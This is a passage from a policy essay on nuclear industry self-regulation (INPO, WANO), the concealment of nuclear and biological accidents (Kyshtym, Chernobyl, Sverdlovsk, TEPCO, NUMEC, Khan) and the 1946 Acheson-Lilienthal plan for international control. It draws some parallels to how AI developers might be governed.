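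After Three Mile Island, the owners of other American reactors realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this predicament. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and he brought many of the Navy's habits to INPO.

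Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act had made every nuclear plant owner liable for part of the damage from any owner's accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the owners still set up no effective body to police one another until one of them had a disaster. The prospect of having to pay was apparently too remote to make them act sooner.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). All 22 companies licensed to run or build American power reactors are members. INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. The teams include engineers and managers from other utilities, who know where a plant's problems are likely to be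 hidden. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from the industry, and expected to borrow another 650 for short visits in 2025.

After a visit the utility receives a list of weaknesses and a numerical rating. At a closed session of INPO's annual conference, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A low ranking embarrasses the executives, who control the maintenance budget, in front of the peers whose opinion they value most. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the head of one utility admitted that he knew more about his nuclear plant than about his coal plants.

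INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities jointly own and that covers damage to their own plants. A bad evaluation can raise a utility's premium, so unlike the equal payments under Price-Anderson, the premium falls if the owner becomes safer. If a utility ignores INPO's advice, INPO can complain to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. NEIL insures only INPO members, so a suspended utility could lose its cover.

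### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO faced its biggest test at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found what INPO later described in a letter as "clear evidence of declining performance", and told the company's two most senior executives. The company did not correct the problems.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC later proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

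The company then proposed a reorganisation, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, rejected it because most of the managers who had failed for years would keep key jobs. The company's president resigned in February 1988, after Pate's criticism became public, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Trout, drawing on Rees, writes that INPO engineered the removal of both top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC. The reactors stayed shut until 1989.

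INPO had spotted the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but private criticism was not enough. The NRC could stop the plant from earning money, and INPO could then tell the regulator and the company's board, with some authority, that the managers had to go. Trout also cites research that industry self-regulation lasts only while companies fear stricter regulation. It is therefore worrying that the NRC has proposed to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*. If the NRC does less, INPO will have to find more of the problems itself, with a weaker threat of regulation to back its criticism.

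### The price of confidentiality

INPO keeps its reports private because it thinks plant staff would say less if neighbours or lawyers could read them. When it finds a problem that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility, and reports the problem itself if the utility does not. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release INPO reports to a public-interest group. People who live near a reactor therefore cannot find out how the industry ranks it, although the insurer can.

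Utilities that depend on one another's reputations also have a reason to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out in court. According to Trout, other reactor owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

Peer reviewers can also miss the same problems as the regulator. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. NRC inspectors and INPO's evaluators had both visited the plant while the hole was growing. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. This is the weakness in backups that Sagan described, since a second check adds little if it relies on the same assurances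 from the owner as the first.

There is still a good case that INPO made plants better. A typical American reactor can now supply over 93 per cent of its maximum output, while around 1980 the average plant produced less than 60 per cent. Workers' radiation doses are close to record lows. But the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants later changed owners, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The industry has run roughly 100 reactors for 45 years, or about 4,500 reactor-years, without another meltdown. By the same arithmetic as for the Navy, a rate above one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years is unlikely.

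### Why the worldwide version is weaker

Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It now covers more than 400 reactors and uses much the same standards as INPO, which runs WANO's Atlanta centre. The main difference is that a bad review has weaker consequences under WANO. The IAEA notes that WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments. Its members have no common insurer to raise their premiums, and they answer to different national regulators. Many are state companies with no domestic competitors, so their governments could hardly close them for losing WANO membership.

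Fukushima exposed a weakness in WANO's reviews. TEPCO was a member, but WANO's reviewers examined how a plant was run and largely took its design, including its sea wall, for granted. A month after the accident, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO then added emergency planning to its reviews and began to increase its staff from 170 to nearly 400, as Dalrymple reported. It also moved from a review at least every six years to one every four. It now collects about 60 performance measures from each reactor every quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

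These reforms do more to help WANO find problems than to get them fixed. In 2012 its president, Vladimir Asmolov, called for it to publish its reviews, which might have put some public pressure on bad operators. The incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, refused, telling Nuclear Engineering International that people speak differently when they know their words will be public. Such secrecy is less of a problem for INPO because an insurer and a strong regulator back it.

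### Could rivals copy it?

Naval Reactors and INPO both employ people who understand the machinery, collect reports of small faults, and take bad news to someone who can act on it. Both can also impose a penalty that operators fear, either the end of a naval career or a higher insurance bill. A government could build most of this into a new state programme, but it is harder to do among companies that gain when a rival fails.

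Suppose that by sharing a safety lesson, a company would cut the yearly chance of a rival's accident by d. The accident would cost the company L through new rules and lost public trust, but bring it G from the rival's customers. If sharing costs c a year, it pays only when

d × (L − G) > c

If d is 0.001, L is $10 billion and the company would gain nothing from the rival's customers, sharing is worth $10 million a year to it. If it would gain $8 billion from those customers, sharing is worth only $2 million a year. In 1979 most American utilities had their own territories, so G was close to zero. Some now compete and still share safety information through INPO, but power companies have few technical secrets to lose.

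After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled partly on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It warned against putting the institute under the industry's main lobby group. The industry nevertheless set up its safety centre inside that group in 2011. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because doing so would damage its credibility.

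Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers face the same shared danger as the utilities, since one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. But he expects competition to tempt each company to cut corners. He also thinks the Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI systems in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest when there is no independent certifier. It leaves open whether an industry body with its own accredited laboratories or auditors could do better.

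Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer they own together. Each developer would then pay in advance for its rivals' carelessness, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect them all. The inspectors would probably have to be permanent staff, because no developer would want a competitor's engineers looking through its systems.

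## Secrecy, theft and the reporting of accidents

Governments that hold nuclear material or dangerous pathogens have a stronger reason for secrecy than INPO does, because a thief or a hostile state could use the information. But withholding it from foreign spies usually also means withholding it from engineers at other plants, local doctors and the legislature, who might have corrected a fault or limited the harm.

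### The explosion at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The tank's cooling had failed unnoticed, and the waste dried out and heated up until it blew off the 160-tonne concrete cover. The wind carried about a tenth of the radioactivity over an area where 270,000 people lived. Historians call the explosion the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town, because Mayak's own closed city did not appear on public maps.

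Soviet officials moved 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within two weeks. Another 2,280 people stayed for about eight months, and 8,300 more for 11 to 22 months. The government gave them no explanation. According to Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal, the regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky were northern lights. Police guarded the most contaminated land, but villagers kept using parts of it for hay and grazing, partly because nobody had officially told them it was radioactive. Secrecy therefore probably increased people's radiation doses.

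The secrecy also kept a warning from everyone else who stored such waste, including the American government at its Hanford plutonium site. When Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry.

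The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal memo, supports only part of that. It advised against publishing an account because the agency might be drawn into the American debate about nuclear safety and waste. But it also called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", so the agency cannot have had a very clear picture of what happened. Some years later, *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, by Soran and Stillman, two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still treated the accident as an unsolved puzzle.

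The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years after it happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official news agency explained the long silence by saying the plant was military.

American officials had given the same reason. In 1988 congressional investigators released a memo by a scientist at DuPont, the company that ran the government's weapons reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The memo listed 30 significant reactor incidents going back to 1957. DuPont had reported them to the local office of the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Energy Department's leaders in Washington said they had never heard of them. None of the incidents did nearly as much damage as Kyshtym, but they were kept secret for almost as long.

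### The flaw in Chernobyl's shutdown system

Operators stop a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into its core. In the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, a length of graphite hung below each absorber. When a fully raised rod was lowered, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds.

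Soviet engineers measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one of them the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the chief designer told the other plants about it, said he would change the design, and recommended limiting how many rods operators could raise fully. He did not change the design, and the limit was never added to the operating instructions. Many people seem to have thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

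Operators at Chernobyl knew they had to keep a minimum number of control rods in the core, but they thought the purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had explained that the shutdown system depended on this minimum. The plant's staff also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, after which a government commission had asked for a faster shutdown system.

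On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl raised almost all the control rods during a test, then pressed the shutdown button, which lowered them again. The reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA thinks the descending rods were probably a decisive factor, but it is not certain what started the power surge.

The reactor's designer had warned the plants in writing before the Chernobyl accident, so the failure at that stage was as much one of not acting on a warning as of secrecy. A private American manufacturer had similarly failed to pass on a clear warning about the valve that later stuck at Three Mile Island. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government deliberately concealed defects in the reactor's design. Its investigators had reports describing them by early June 1986, but in August a Soviet delegation left them out of the account it gave the world's experts at a meeting in Vienna.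 The delegation's leader, Valery Legasov, told reporters that the designer was guilty only of not foreseeing the "awkward and silly acts of the operators", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

The IAEA's safety advisers found the Soviet account plausible and did not look for another. They finished their report within a month, and the Director General had submitted it to the agency's board by the time the IAEA issued *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), a note to member states. Western analysts then found that they could not reproduce such a violent power surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987, a Soviet commission documented it in 1991, and the IAEA revised its conclusions in 1992.

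Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty the night of the Chernobyl accident, spent four years in prison. In *How it was* (1991), he blamed the reactor's design entirely. The IAEA's advisers did not, because the operators had changed the test procedure on the spot while the reactor was in an unplanned state. But they withdrew several of the rule violations they had listed in 1986, because no such rules had existed.

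### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The laboratory was part of a weapons programme that an international treaty had banned.

The American government consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he doubted there had been a leak, because the intelligence was mostly second-hand. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with figures for 96 cases and 64 deaths, and Meselson and several colleagues thought the doctors' account was plausible but needed more evidence. He kept asking to visit, and Russia let his team in after the Soviet Union collapsed.

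The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' private notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with families, and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They removed three names from the list because preserved tissue did not confirm anthrax, and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes, for a total of 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

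Meselson's team then worked out where the patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Of the 66 patients, living and dead, whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had probably been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres south from the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day, and not again before people began to fall ill on 4 April. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air on 2 April.

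This evidence is unusually strong because several independent records point to the same day and place. It does not explain what went wrong inside, but Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

The army did not tell the civilian health authorities about the leak, according to Dawn. Local doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, and medical workers then went to patients' homes, gave their households antibiotics, disinfected kitchens and took samples of meat. If they had known that the wind had carried the anthrax, they could have gone straight to a ceramics factory in its path where 18 of the patients worked. In the team's table of cases, at least 35 of the 66 people who died fell ill on or after 10 April, eight days or more after the leak, so a warning on the first day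 might have saved some of them.

In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military work had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region at the time. His own committee on biological disarmament then cast doubt on the admission.

### What companies report, and what TEPCO hid

American power companies have much less freedom to keep accidents secret. Under a rule that the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island, a company must telephone the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown and eight to report serious damage to one of the main safety barriers. A written report on most such events is due within 60 days. The NRC publishes the notifications, so other operators and the plant's neighbours can read them.

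Under a 1974 law, directors and senior officers of a company that owns a nuclear plant or supplies its parts must tell the NRC if they learn of a defect, including a design fault, that could create a substantial safety hazard. They can be fined if they knowingly fail to do so. The law was already in force when the warning about the stuck valve failed to get through, so a duty to report does not guarantee that warnings reach those who need them.

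These reporting rules work better for obvious events, such as a shutdown, than for slow damage that an owner would rather not look for. In 2006 the company that ran Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about past inspections. It paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

TEPCO, which also had a legal duty to report, hid problems for much longer. In August 2002 Japan's regulator announced 29 suspected cases, some dating from the 1980s, in which staff had falsified inspection results or concealed cracks at 13 of the company's 17 reactors. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected one of the reactors for General Electric, had alerted the Japanese government two years earlier. Officials gave TEPCO information that identified him and left much of the investigation to the company.

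A badly designed rule was part of the cause. Japan had no standard for how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, and in effect expected old parts to be as good as new, so an engineer who reported a harmless crack might cause a long and expensive shutdown. Japan introduced a standard in 2003.

A company has a financial reason to report a fault if

R < q × F

where R is the cost of reporting, q is the chance that someone will find out if it stays silent, and F is what it will lose if they do. Suppose that a report would lead to a 60-day shutdown, at the $720,000 a day that a large American reactor might lose. Then R is about $43 million. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $864 million. With a 50 per cent chance it only has to exceed $86 million. Regulators can seldom impose fines of either size, so they rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to raise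 q, and on their power to close plants to raise F. TEPCO's top executives resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were out of service for inspections.

The scandal did not expose every accident. In 2007, after the government had ordered all power companies to review their records, TEPCO reported that control rods had slipped out of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi during maintenance in November 1978. The reactor had probably run an unplanned chain reaction for seven and a half hours. Had other plants known, they could have checked for the same fault. It caused a similar accident in 1999 at a reactor run by another Japanese company, which also hid the accident.

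### Why the IAEA has to wait for a call

The Soviet government did not tell other countries about Chernobyl until the evening of 28 April 1986, almost three days after the explosion. By then workers at a Swedish power plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes, and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect in October. A state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify any country that the radioactivity may reach, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. The IAEA passes the information on. The duty covers military reactors as well as civilian ones, but states may choose whether to report accidents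 with nuclear weapons.

The convention gives the IAEA no power to enter a site after an accident and sets no penalty for failing to report one. It applies only if radioactivity crosses or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it does. The Kyshtym accident might not have qualified, because most of the fallout landed within a few hundred kilometres, inside the Soviet Union.

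In 2017, outsiders traced a radioactive release to a likely source without the state's help, but they could not confirm it. In late September and October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that reactors produce. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. A large group of European scientists later used weather records to trace the cloud to the southern Urals and named the Mayak plant as the likely source. Russia denied it, and nobody outside could go to the plant and check. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right.

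The World Health Organization has slightly more power over outbreaks of disease. Under rules that its members revised in 2005, it can ask a government to confirm reports from doctors or the press, and the government must reply within 24 hours. Such a rule would have helped at Sverdlovsk, where accounts of the outbreak reached Western newspapers within a year, but the Soviet government would still have blamed contaminated meat. The organisation also still has no right to inspect a laboratory.

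### Spies in the Manhattan Project

Secrecy can delay a rival and keep weapon-usable material from thieves. The Manhattan Project, a wartime state programme, had censored mail, fenced towns and its own security force. Yet at least two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory gave the Soviet Union important information about the bomb, without knowing about each other.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941. British security officers had reports that he was a communist, but British scientists needed him, and the Americans accepted Britain's word that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist who had joined the laboratory at 18, contacted Soviet agents on his own initiative because he thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous.

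Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss their work with one another. This probably helped them finish sooner, but it also meant that one spy could learn a great deal. A custodian that needs clever people to solve problems together cannot avoid this risk entirely, whether it is a firm, a state or an international body.

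The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, probably a year or two earlier than it could have without the spies. American secrecy had been effective at keeping Americans uninformed. Harry Truman learned the full story of the bomb only after he became President in April 1945, when Soviet scientists had already been reading reports from Los Alamos for months.

In Hatz's review, researchers draw opposite lessons for AI from this period. Toby Ord concludes that because secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind a secretive AI developer, so the developer should not leave safety research until the last moment. Other researchers in the review argue that secrecy damages deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires.

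American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall as spies by reading old Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and went to prison. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, because a trial could have revealed that the United States had broken the code. The US government released the telegrams in 1995.

### Missing uranium in Pennsylvania

It can be difficult for a custodian to tell when uranium is missing, even though removing it, unlike copying a secret document, leaves less material to weigh. One example is the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company that made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, from 1959. It made some of this fuel from highly enriched uranium that belonged to the government.

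In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission took an inventory at the NUMEC plant and calculated that 178 kilograms of uranium had gone missing since the plant opened, according to *The NUMEC Affair*, Mattson's introduction to a collection of declassified documents. The Commission attributed about 84 kilograms to known kinds of processing loss but could not explain the remaining 94, which would be enough for several bombs. By 1968 the total missing had reached 269 kilograms.

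Two explanations have competed ever since. One is ordinary loss. History News Network's *Did Israel steal uranium from a town in Pennsylvania in the 1960s?* notes that at nuclear sites in general, uranium collects in pipes, filters and floors, and some leaves with the waste. Congressional auditors found in 1967 that NUMEC's losses came to about 1.2 per cent of what it had received. The plant had handled more than 20 tonnes, so a small percentage error in measuring waste could account for enough material for many bombs. The shortage also kept growing under a later owner, though more slowly.

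The other explanation is that someone sent the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to Israeli officials, and four Israelis with links to intelligence visited the plant in 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium containers onto a truck one night in 1965. The most important evidence is a CIA finding that nobody outside the government can check. A former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his diary that the CIA had found traces of American uranium near Israel's reactor at Dimona. Mattson believes the traces came from unusually highly enriched uranium, which only one American plant produced and NUMEC processed for the Navy.

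Shapiro denied any theft, and the Justice Department never charged him. Mattson calls the evidence for theft strong but not incontrovertible. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, considers it beyond reasonable doubt in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*. The two had already made the case together, most recently in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014). Theft seems more likely than not if the accounts of the CIA's samples are accurate, but the samples would show only that some uranium reached Israel, not how much or who sent it.

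The evidence of institutional failure is clearer than the evidence of a crime. Commission staff admitted in 1966 that their accounting rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility". A company that lost government uranium had to pay for it, and the Commission assumed that this would make the company careful. Such liability can deter waste, but not a buyer who values the material far above its price. On one contract, the Commission valued 61 missing kilograms at $736,600. At that rate, the unexplained 94 kilograms would have cost about $1.1 million, which a government that wanted a bomb would gladly have paid.

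The Commission also had a reason not to investigate too closely, since it was trying to build up a private nuclear industry. Robert Alvarez, a former Energy Department adviser, told Thomas, a reporter at the Valley News Dispatch, that the Commission was handing out nuclear material "like it was candy". In February 1966 the Commission's chairman told Congress that an FBI inquiry was unnecessary. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask about the missing uranium.

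Later investigators could not see all the evidence, because the CIA kept some of it from the FBI and the NRC. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) describes a secret 1978 review by Congress's auditors, which did not solve the mystery. The government did not release the review for 32 years.

State ownership would not have solved the accounting problem. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian state plant in Podolsk, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. His managers did not notice, because the plant's books allowed for some loss in processing. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with some neighbours suspected of stealing batteries.

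### A subcontractor in Amsterdam

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took the designs for his country's uranium enrichment programme from Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium in centrifuges. In 1972 Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner.

A. Q. Khan had only a low-level security clearance when he joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO, but he visited the uranium enrichment plant at Almelo within days of starting work. In late 1974 FDO sent him there for 16 days to help translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. FDO, the plant's operator and the Dutch security service each seem to have relied on the others to control what he saw.

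Frits Veerman, a colleague, noticed classified drawings in Khan's home and warned his managers, who did little. Dutch officials became suspicious in 1975 after Khan asked odd questions at a trade fair, and his employer moved him to other work. That December he left for Pakistan and did not return. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If so, protecting an intelligence operation did far more damage here than at NUMEC, because Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

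Veerman lost his job. German television made the case public in 1979. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

Three countries had pooled their designs, so each depended on the other two, and on all their contractors, to keep the secret. If one organisation has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 10 per cent. If 15 organisations hold the same designs and their risks are independent, the chance over the same period is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. A national programme with as many contractors would have the same problem, but it is harder to keep the number small in an international programme because each member expects its own firms to get a share of the work.

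### Who hid what, and for how long

| Custodian | What stayed hidden | For how long | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons plant | The Kyshtym explosion | 19 years until a public account, 32 until the state admitted it | A scientist in exile |
| US weapons plant under a contractor | Reactor incidents at Savannah River | Up to 31 years | Congressional investigators |
| Soviet military laboratory | The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | 13 years until Yeltsin's statement | Press reports, then outside scientists |
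| Soviet reactor designers | The shutdown flaw | About 4 years from other countries | Western calculations |
| TEPCO, a private company | Cracks and false inspection records | More than 10 years | A contractor's inspector |
| TEPCO | An accidental chain reaction | 28 years | A review that the government ordered |
| US government | Hall's spying | 44 years after the FBI questioned him | Release of decoded telegrams |
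| US government and NUMEC | Evidence about the missing uranium | More than 40 years, and some is still secret | Information requests and appeals |
| Urenco's Dutch partner and the Dutch state | Khan's access to designs | More than 3 years after he left | German television |

TEPCO, a private company, hid its accidental chain reaction for almost as long as the Soviet state hid the far larger accident at Kyshtym. But TEPCO had to falsify records to do so, and the regulator could keep its reactors closed after discovering this. A weapons programme can usually classify an accident report without breaking any law. The IAEA published a misleading account of Chernobyl because it had to rely on a member state, not because it was concealing the flaw there, and it took six years to correct the account.

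Outsiders or junior employees exposed most of these secrets, and they often suffered for it. Custodians of every kind could therefore learn of more faults by protecting people like Sugaoka and Veerman, without publishing anything a thief could use. The table can include only secrets that came out, so it is impossible to say how many others remain. It probably misses more of them in closed states, where an inspector has no independent regulator or newspaper to go to.

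## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In early 1946, five advisers to the US State Department concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop a government, open or closed, from using civilian atomic energy as cover for building a bomb. They proposed that an international body own and run the dangerous parts of the industry.

David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board of advisers. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey telephone company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the board spent seven weeks on the problem, began by looking for a workable inspection system, and agreed unanimously that inspection alone would not work. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean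 Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that appointed the board.

### Why inspection would not be enough

In 1946 the board objected to the obvious plan, a treaty that would ban atomic weapons but let each country keep its own mines and reactors, with inspectors to check for violations. It argued that most of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs. Both require uranium ore and refineries, and a reactor built for power can also make plutonium. Inspectors who found such a reactor would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

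The board thought inspection would require an enormous and unhappy staff. One plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students. Few good engineers would want such a job, and the board compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were checking, and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

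A treaty would also leave the motive to cheat in place. A government that suspected its neighbour of building a bomb would have a strong reason to build its own, and every inspection would remind both countries that nobody trusted them. Governments later set up an inspection agency much like the arrangement the board had rejected.

### Making the plant itself the warning

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Nobody else could legally do any of this, and the board called the opening of a national mine a "red light". Inspectors would not need to guess at motives, because any national mine or plutonium reactor would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

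Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain country is secretly trying to build a bomb. If honest and dishonest countries are equally likely to have uranium mines, finding one leaves the chance at 5 per cent. Now suppose that national mines are illegal, and that inspectors would find one in half of all dishonest countries but only one in a thousand honest ones. Finding a mine then raises the chance to

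(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001)

or about 96 per cent.

The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The board expected rich deposits only in certain kinds of rock, and the authority's geologists would need access to every country to look for them. Its engineers would learn about other atomic work by helping the people who did it. To enter a suspicious site elsewhere, the authority might have to show evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could then ask the government to let the authority in.

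### Which activities were dangerous

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making that into a weapon.

| Dangerous, for the authority alone | Safe, for governments and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
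| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Making and separating plutonium | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

The authority would study bombs itself, because the board wanted it to know of any new danger before a government did. It would also revise which activities counted as safe or dangerous as the technology changed.

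Denaturing meant mixing plutonium or enriched uranium with another form of the same element, so that the material would still work as fuel but not as an explosive. The board estimated that a government seizing the denatured fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. The authority would still have had to make the fuel in dangerous reactors, which would have produced about as much power as the safe ones, so it would have controlled roughly half of the world's atomic power.

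Doubts about denaturing arose at once. Within two weeks of publication, Leslie Groves convened the Manhattan Project's leading scientists to assess the idea, according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the plan and its failure, concludes that denaturing was never technically possible. That is broadly right for plutonium, since in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from plutonium of a grade it classed as reactor fuel. It is too harsh for uranium, because Russia did something close to denaturing when it diluted its weapons uranium for American power plants. But uranium diluted in this way makes new plutonium as the reactor runs. Most power reactors therefore counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had to run nearly the whole industry.

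### Spreading the plants among countries

The authority would have had no army to defend its plants, and the board thought United Nations guards could be little more than a token force. The board instead proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb-ready material as small as it could.

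A government that seized a plant would gain a lead roughly equal to the time other governments took to notice and respond. They would notice the seizure of a plant full of foreign staff within days, whereas a secret national plant might give its owner a lead of years. The arrangement therefore dealt well with the risk of open seizure. Its drawback was that the authority would have to build plants in countries that had none. In 1946 the Soviet Union was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor, so if the plan had collapsed after a few years, the Soviet government might have been closer to a bomb than it would have been alone.

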